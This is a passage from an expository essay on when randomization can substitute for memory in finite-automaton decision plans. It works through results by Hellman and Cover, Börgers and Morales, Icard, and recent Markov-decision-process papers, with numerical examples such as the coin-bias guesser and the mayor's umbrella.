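| Initial state only | Less than random actions only |
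| Actions only | More than a random initial state only |
| Initial state and actions | More than random actions only |
| Transitions only | Not comparable with any of the three classes above |
| Transitions and at least one other part | Strongest, and equal whichever other part is random |

Only one direction of Kuhn's theorem holds in this setting. Random actions can reproduce a lottery over finitely many deterministic automata, but such a lottery can't reproduce a player who tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions in every round forever. The lottery gives at least one infinite sequence of actions a positive probability, whereas every such sequence has probability zero under the coin tosses. The example needs only one player, two actions and an environment that never changes.

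Combining a random initial state with random actions can produce behavior that random actions alone can't. Suppose a person starts with equal chances in a state where they always play b or in a state where they toss a coin between a and b each round. However many times they have played b, they may still play a next, yet the probability that they never play a is 1/2. With random actions alone and finitely many states, if a always has some chance of coming next, that chance can't fall below some fixed minimum, so a is certain to come eventually.

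Random transitions can also renew this kind of uncertainty after every a. With fixed transitions, the number of states the person might be in can never grow, and each a would have to rule out at least one of them, so the uncertainty would eventually disappear. But an automaton with only random transitions has a fixed first action, so it can't copy a person who tosses a coin for the first move. This limitation doesn't hurt the mayor, because one day has no effect on his long-run average.

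Main and Randour show how to replace random actions with a random initial state and random transitions by drawing the next action at the same time as the next state. This can double the number of states for a choice between two actions in an unchanging situation, so their results do not imply that the mayor can do without random actions. Kalai and Solan's proof adds no states because it replaces his random actions with fixed ones that earn at least as much, rather than reproducing his behavior.

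Moving the randomness from one part of a plan to another can require far more memory. Main and Randour construct plans with n states and a random initial state. An automaton that randomizes only its actions needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 states to copy one of these plans, or 1,023 states when n = 10.

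## How much memory randomization can replace: results from 1970 to 2026

Copying a randomized plan exactly can take a lot of memory, but a decision-maker usually only needs to perform as well as the plan. Statisticians were comparing automata by performance thirty years before Kalai and Solan, and Icard later connected their results to the question of whether a person deciding alone should ever randomize.

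### Guessing a coin's bias with two states

In *Learning with Finite Memory* (1970), Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover studied a person who watches an endless series of coin tosses, knows the coin has one of two biases, and keeps guessing which. The person follows a finite automaton with one guess for each state. The guesses don't affect the coin, so the environment is noninteractive, as with the mayor's weather. Hellman and Cover found that the best automaton may need random transitions.

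In Icard's example, an automaton with two states must guess whether a coin lands heads with probability 0.99 or 0.9, each equally likely at the start. The best deterministic automaton guesses 0.99 until the first tails and 0.9 forever after. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but because either coin eventually lands tails, that figure falls to 57% after 200 tosses and almost 50% after 500. By then, guessing from the latest toss alone would be more accurate, at 54.5%.

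The randomized automaton also moves to "0.9" after tails, but after each heads there, it returns to the other state with probability about 0.0335. If the true probability of heads is 0.99, it leaves the correct state with probability 0.01 per toss and returns with probability 0.99 × 0.0335 ≈ 0.033. It therefore spends 0.033/(0.033 + 0.01), or about 77%, of its time in the correct state. If the true probability is 0.9, it enters the correct state with probability 0.1 and leaves with probability 0.9 × 0.0335 ≈ 0.030, which again gives about 77%, and this share does not decline as the tosses continue.

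Going back on one head in 30 is a crude substitute for counting heads. A long run of heads is evidence for 0.99, and the automaton is likely to go back during a long run and unlikely to during a short one. It does better than the deterministic automaton only after roughly 60 tosses. After 25 tosses, it is right 80% of the time, against 85% for the deterministic automaton.

More memory would help as well. Hellman and Cover calculated the lowest long-run error rate that randomized automata with m states can approach. For two equally likely hypotheses, it is

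1/(γ^((m − 1)/2) + 1),

where γ compares the strongest evidence that one toss can give for the first hypothesis with the strongest it can give for the second. Heads is 1.1 times as likely under 0.99 as under 0.9, and tails is 0.1 times as likely, so γ = 1.1/0.1 = 11. The formula gives an error rate of 23% with two states and 8% with three.

Their 1971 result on the memory that randomization can save is more dramatic. For any number n, there is a problem in which a randomized automaton with two states is almost never wrong, while every deterministic automaton with n states does little better than guessing. For example, if tails comes up once in 100 tosses under one hypothesis and once in a million under the other, a randomized automaton with two states can be right about 99% of the time. A deterministic automaton with ten states starts repeating itself after at most ten heads in a row, so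 it can hardly distinguish a run of 100 heads from a run of a million.

### Hellman's limit

Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proved that randomization can replace only a limited number of bits of memory in any one problem. An automaton with B bits of memory has 2^B states. For each problem there is a fixed number b such that, for every B, the best deterministic automaton with B + b bits makes fewer errors than the best randomized one with B bits.

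The proof compares how fast the error rate falls as memory grows. With randomization, it falls exponentially in the number of states. Hellman constructed deterministic automata whose error rate also falls exponentially, though more slowly. These automata can match the randomized rate if they have C times as many states, for some constant C, which requires log₂ C more bits of memory.

For example, a coin may land heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Hellman's deterministic automaton is a counter that moves up one state after heads and down one after tails, stops at the top and bottom, and guesses 60% whenever it is in the upper half. If the coin favors heads, the counter is in each state 1.5 times as often as in the one below, so with k states its error rate is 1/(1.5^(k/2) + 1). For this coin γ = 2.25, so an automaton with m randomized states can't get below an error rate of 1/(1.5^(m − 1)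 + 1). A counter with twice as many states (k = 2m) has a lower error rate than that. Doubling the number of states takes one more bit of memory, so randomization is worth less than one bit here. Four randomized states can't get below an error rate of 22.9%, while an eight-state counter achieves 16.5%.

The limit is consistent with the 1971 result because the constant b depends on the problem. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2020), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, found that the gap between the two exponential rates can be arbitrarily large, so no single b covers every problem. The b extra bits are a negligible fraction of a large memory, but they may be several times the size of a two-state memory, which holds one bit. Randomization therefore matters most for very small memories, like the mayor's.

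Randomization doesn't help with every statistical task, either. The survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) contrasts testing two hypotheses with estimating a coin's bias under squared error. In the estimation task, randomization does not change how fast the error shrinks as memory grows.

### When to try the other machine

Börgers and Morales describe a gambler who can do almost as well with two memory states and randomization as with unlimited memory. Each of his two machines, A and B, pays a fixed amount of 0, x or 1. Two states are too few to record whether he has already tried the other machine.

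He can recover part of this information by always starting with A. Then, whenever he is at B, he knows he has tried A, even though he can't remember it. But when A pays x, he still can't tell whether he has tried B.

Let p be the probability that he moves to B after A pays x, and let d be his discount factor, the value now of one unit in the next round. His choice of p matters only if A pays x and B pays either 0 or 1. If B pays 0, every visit to B wastes a round, and his discounted average payoff per round is

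x/(1 + dp),

which falls as p rises. If B pays 1, he stays there once he finds it, and his average is

((1 − d)x + dp)/(1 − d + dp),

which rises with p. The two cases are equally likely, so he should maximize the sum. For x = 1/2, the slope of the sum is zero when

(1 − d + dp)/(1 + dp) = √(1 − d),

and solving for p gives p = √(1 − d)/d. This is more than 1 when d is below about 0.62, so an impatient gambler should always move.

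| Discount factor | Best p | Payoff if B pays 0 (unlimited memory) | Payoff if B pays 1 (unlimited memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.380 (0.455) | 0.880 (0.950) |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.455 (0.495) | 0.955 (0.995) |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.495 (0.500) | 0.995 (1.000) |

Börgers and Morales prove that, for every x between 0 and 1, the loss from having only two states vanishes as d approaches 1. With d = 0.99, the gambler cares about roughly the next 100 rounds. He tries B about once every ten rounds, so if B pays 1, he finds out early enough to benefit, and if B pays 0, he wastes only about one round in eleven. A more patient gambler can experiment less often and still find the better machine soon enough to benefit. This reverses the usual result for such problems, in which patient people experiment more because information is worth more to them.

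The gambler needs only one lucky move, after which he can stay at the better machine forever. The mayor can't gain from patience in this way because he has to time his move correctly in every three-day cycle. His average remains at 3/4 however long he continues.

In Börgers and Morales's companion example, exactly one of the two machines succeeds in each round, and the best two-state plan is deterministic. The gambler stays after a success and switches after a failure, because he needs to know only the latest payoff.

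### Icard's thesis and Jaynes's dictum

Icard argues that limited memory is a reason to randomize even for an agent who can find the best plan without effort. Icard treats this as separate from the need to save thinking, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes had emphasized. In a book published in 2003, Jaynes wrote that for any randomized method there is a nonrandomized one that gets better results from the same data "but requires more thinking". Icard accepts that this describes many uses of randomization. For example, a goalkeeper who has no time to work out where the kicker will aim may do best to dive at random.

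The mayor's case supports Icard's side. The mayor has no more thinking to do, but he still tosses a coin because the better deterministic plan needs a third memory state. Hellman's theorem resembles Jaynes's dictum, except that the better nonrandomized method requires more bits instead of more thinking, so someone whose memory is fixed can't use it.

Computer scientists usually ask a different question about randomness, and their answer supports Icard less. He reports that most of them expect randomization to add nothing to what a computer can do in a reasonable time, or with memory that grows only logarithmically with the size of the input. But both limits are defined without regard to constant factors, so a saving like the one bit in Hellman's counter would make no difference under them.

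One of Icard's examples is weaker than the others. A restaurant owner wants to estimate how many different customers came in a year without keeping a list. She can randomly choose a formula that turns each customer's name into a number between 0 and 1, remember only the smallest number so far, and divide 1 by it at the end. No deterministic method with so little memory works for every possible sequence of customers. But she randomizes only once, at the start. If she knew how likely each sequence was, some fixed formula would do at least as well on average, by the weighted-average argument. Randomizing protects her against the worst case, which Kalai and Solan describe as playing against an imaginary antagonist.

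Icard also cites a pigeon experiment that Armando Machado published in 1993. The birds pecked a left or a right key and received food more often when their pecks included all sequences of a given length equally often. When the length was one, they learned to alternate, and when it was two, they learned to repeat left, left, right, right. When it was three, the shortest perfect pattern has eight steps, and no bird learned it. Almost all of them pecked in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from random. This fits the idea that pigeons randomize when a deterministic plan takes too much memory, but Icard acknowledges that the eight-step pattern is also hard to discover.

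### Results from 2024 to 2026

Computer scientists who design controllers also have a practical interest in replacing memory with randomization, because each extra memory state makes a good plan harder to compute. Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Mean-Payoff Optimization under Local Stability Constraints*, give an example with two positions, A and B. Each step at A earns 1 unit of one good, and each step at B earns 8 units of another. The aim is to keep the average of each good close to 1 in every window of eight consecutive steps. A window's score is the sum of the two averages' distances from 1, or 5 if either good is missing, and lower scores are better.

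The best plan repeats a cycle of seven steps at A and one at B. It scores 1/8 and needs seven memory states to count the steps at A. Klaška and colleagues report that with fewer states, some randomized plan beats every deterministic one.

With one state, the best deterministic plan alternates between A and B and scores 3.5. With two, it goes A, A, B and scores 2. With three, it goes A, A, A, B and scores 1.25. Now suppose that a plan with one state leaves A with probability p and always returns from B. It spends a fraction p/(1 + p) of its steps at B, and a fraction (1 − p)⁷/(1 + p) of windows contain no B at all. Its average score works out to

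(9p + 6(1 − p)⁷)/(1 + p) − 1,

which is lowest at about p = 0.27, where it is roughly 1.44. In this example, randomizing is worth more than one extra state but less than two.

Klaška and colleagues also ran their algorithm on 100 larger problems and found that randomized plans stayed fairly close to the optimum even with too few memory states. They conclude that randomization makes up for missing memory. The comparison with the optimum does not show how much randomization contributed, since that would require a comparison with deterministic plans of the same size.

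Randomization can sometimes replace memory completely. In *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, Randour (2025) describes a player who must visit each of two places infinitely often. A deterministic plan needs one bit of memory to track which place comes next. A player with no memory who chooses at random each time succeeds with probability one, because the goal sets no deadlines and long gaps between visits don't matter. Randomizing helps the mayor much less because he has to be right on particular days.

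*Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (2026) reports a much larger reduction in memory for a harder problem, in which the player must keep a long-run average above zero while also satisfying a condition on which events keep recurring. Randomization reduces the memory required from doubly exponential to linear, but some is still needed. The paper leaves open whether the transitions have to be random or whether random actions would be enough. It also leaves open how well a randomized plan can do with too little memory, which is close to one of the questions Kalai and Solan asked in 2000.

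Randomizing can also help when memory is not limited. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Akshay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) considers a controller that tries to keep a system's probability distribution concentrated on few states. The controller's goal is to keep entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, low at every step. In one example, either deterministic choice leads to a peak entropy of ln 5, or about 1.61, while a fair coin lowers the peak to about 1.50. The coin helps even if the controller knows the full distribution at every step. The weighted-average argument does not apply here because peak entropy is not an average over outcomes.

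### The price of a coin

Kalai and Solan left the cost of randomizing out of their calculations. Piccione and Rubinstein objected to making random devices part of the definition of rational behavior, because it is "not at all obvious" that a decision-maker has one. Without one, the absent-minded driver could choose only between "exit" and "continue".

Hellman reported a similar objection from engineers, who pointed out that ordinary computers have no natural source of randomness and would need extra memory to imitate one. He answered that a deterministic automaton needs only a fixed number of extra bits to match a randomized one, and that it should not use them to generate pseudorandom numbers. His counters use all their memory to track evidence.

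A pseudorandom number generator is a deterministic automaton, so it needs memory states of its own. In the mayor's case, if he had even one state to spare for a generator, he could use it to count the rainy days instead and be right every time.

A person could also take randomness from the surroundings. Someone watching coin tosses can treat some of them as random bits, but Berg and colleagues point out in their survey that storing those bits takes memory, which becomes clear when one counts the states of a deterministic automaton. The mayor cannot do this because his weather is perfectly predictable, so he needs a source of randomness outside both his memory and the weather.

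Icard is more optimistic about finding a source of randomness. He suggests that for many purposes it is enough to check whether the second hand of a clock shows an odd or even number. He also cites evidence that the firing of nerve cells looks random, and that people produce fairly good random sequences when they play for money against an opponent. He says it is an open question how far people can use the noise in their own nerve cells to make decisions.

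### Plans that can consult a clock

If the mayor has a clock that shows how many days have passed, not just whether that number is odd or even, he has no reason to randomize.

An absentminded decision maker with a numbered calendar can toss coins in advance, write each result next to a date, and look it up when the day comes. No date occurs twice, so he never faces the same situation twice and is no longer absentminded. By Isbell's result, some deterministic plan is then at least as good as any randomized one.

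With the best list for the short seasons, he stays in "umbrella" after days 1, 4, 7 and so on, and moves to "no umbrella" after days 2, 5, 8 and so on. He returns to "umbrella" after each sunny day. This plan has two memory states and is right every day.

The same reasoning explains a small gain from randomizing in *Multiagent Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2026). Two agents without memory try to minimize the expected time until at least one of them reaches a target. Agent 1 always arrives after exactly four steps. The expected time is 3.308 steps if agent 2 follows its best deterministic plan and 3.300 if it randomizes. Agent 1's arrival acts as a deadline, so if agent 2 could count steps, it would face an ordinary problem with a time limit and would not need to randomize.

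Keeping track of time, even in a very limited way, can help more than randomizing. In another example from Akshay and colleagues, the entropy reaches at least 0.77 at some step under every plan without memory, randomized or not. It stays below 0.74 under a plan that alternates between two actions, using one on odd steps and the other on even steps.

But a clock is also a form of memory. Berg and colleagues note that keeping time over n observations takes about log₂ n bits, and that treating the clock as free leads to absurd results, such as three states being enough to tell two hypotheses apart with arbitrarily small error. They therefore restrict their survey to automata whose rules stay the same over time, as Kalai and Solan do in their examples. A clock for the short seasons only has to count to three and start again, but keeping it in his head would take the mayor three memory states,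 as many as he needs to be right every day without it.
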